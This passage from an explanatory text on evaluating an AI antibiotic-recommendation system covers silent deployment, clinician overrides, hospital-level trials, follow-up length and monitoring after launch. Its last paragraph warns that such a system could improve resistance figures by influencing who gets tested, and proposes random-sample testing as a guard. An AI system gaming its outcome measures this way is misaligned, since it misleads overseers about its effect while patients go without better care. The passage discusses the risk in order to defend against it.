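In silent use, the system makes recommendations that doctors do not see. This can expose dangerous advice at little risk, but it doesn't measure the policy's effect on resistance, because doctors still choose the drugs. Once doctors see the advice, they may accept, change or ignore it, so a trial evaluates the doctor and the system together. Zhao asks researchers to state when clinicians can override a recommendation and how the analysis treats overrides.

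A trial of an antibiotic policy should probably assign whole hospitals or communities to the policy or to usual care, because patients on one ward share bacteria. If researchers assigned individual patients, a rise in resistance under the policy would also harm the comparison group, and they could miss it. The trial must also last long enough to measure delayed harm. If 1% of the pressure towards resistance faded each day, a 30-day follow-up would miss most of the harm from a prescription given on the first day, while a year would capture 97%.

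Zhao recommends monitoring the system's actions, outcomes in different groups, overrides and data quality after launch, and reviewing or withdrawing the system if these change materially. For antibiotics, the resistance figures need particular protection, because a system that influences who gets tested can improve them without improving care. A hospital could guard against this by also testing a random sample of patients with suspected infections, whatever the system recommends, and judging resistance from that sample alone.
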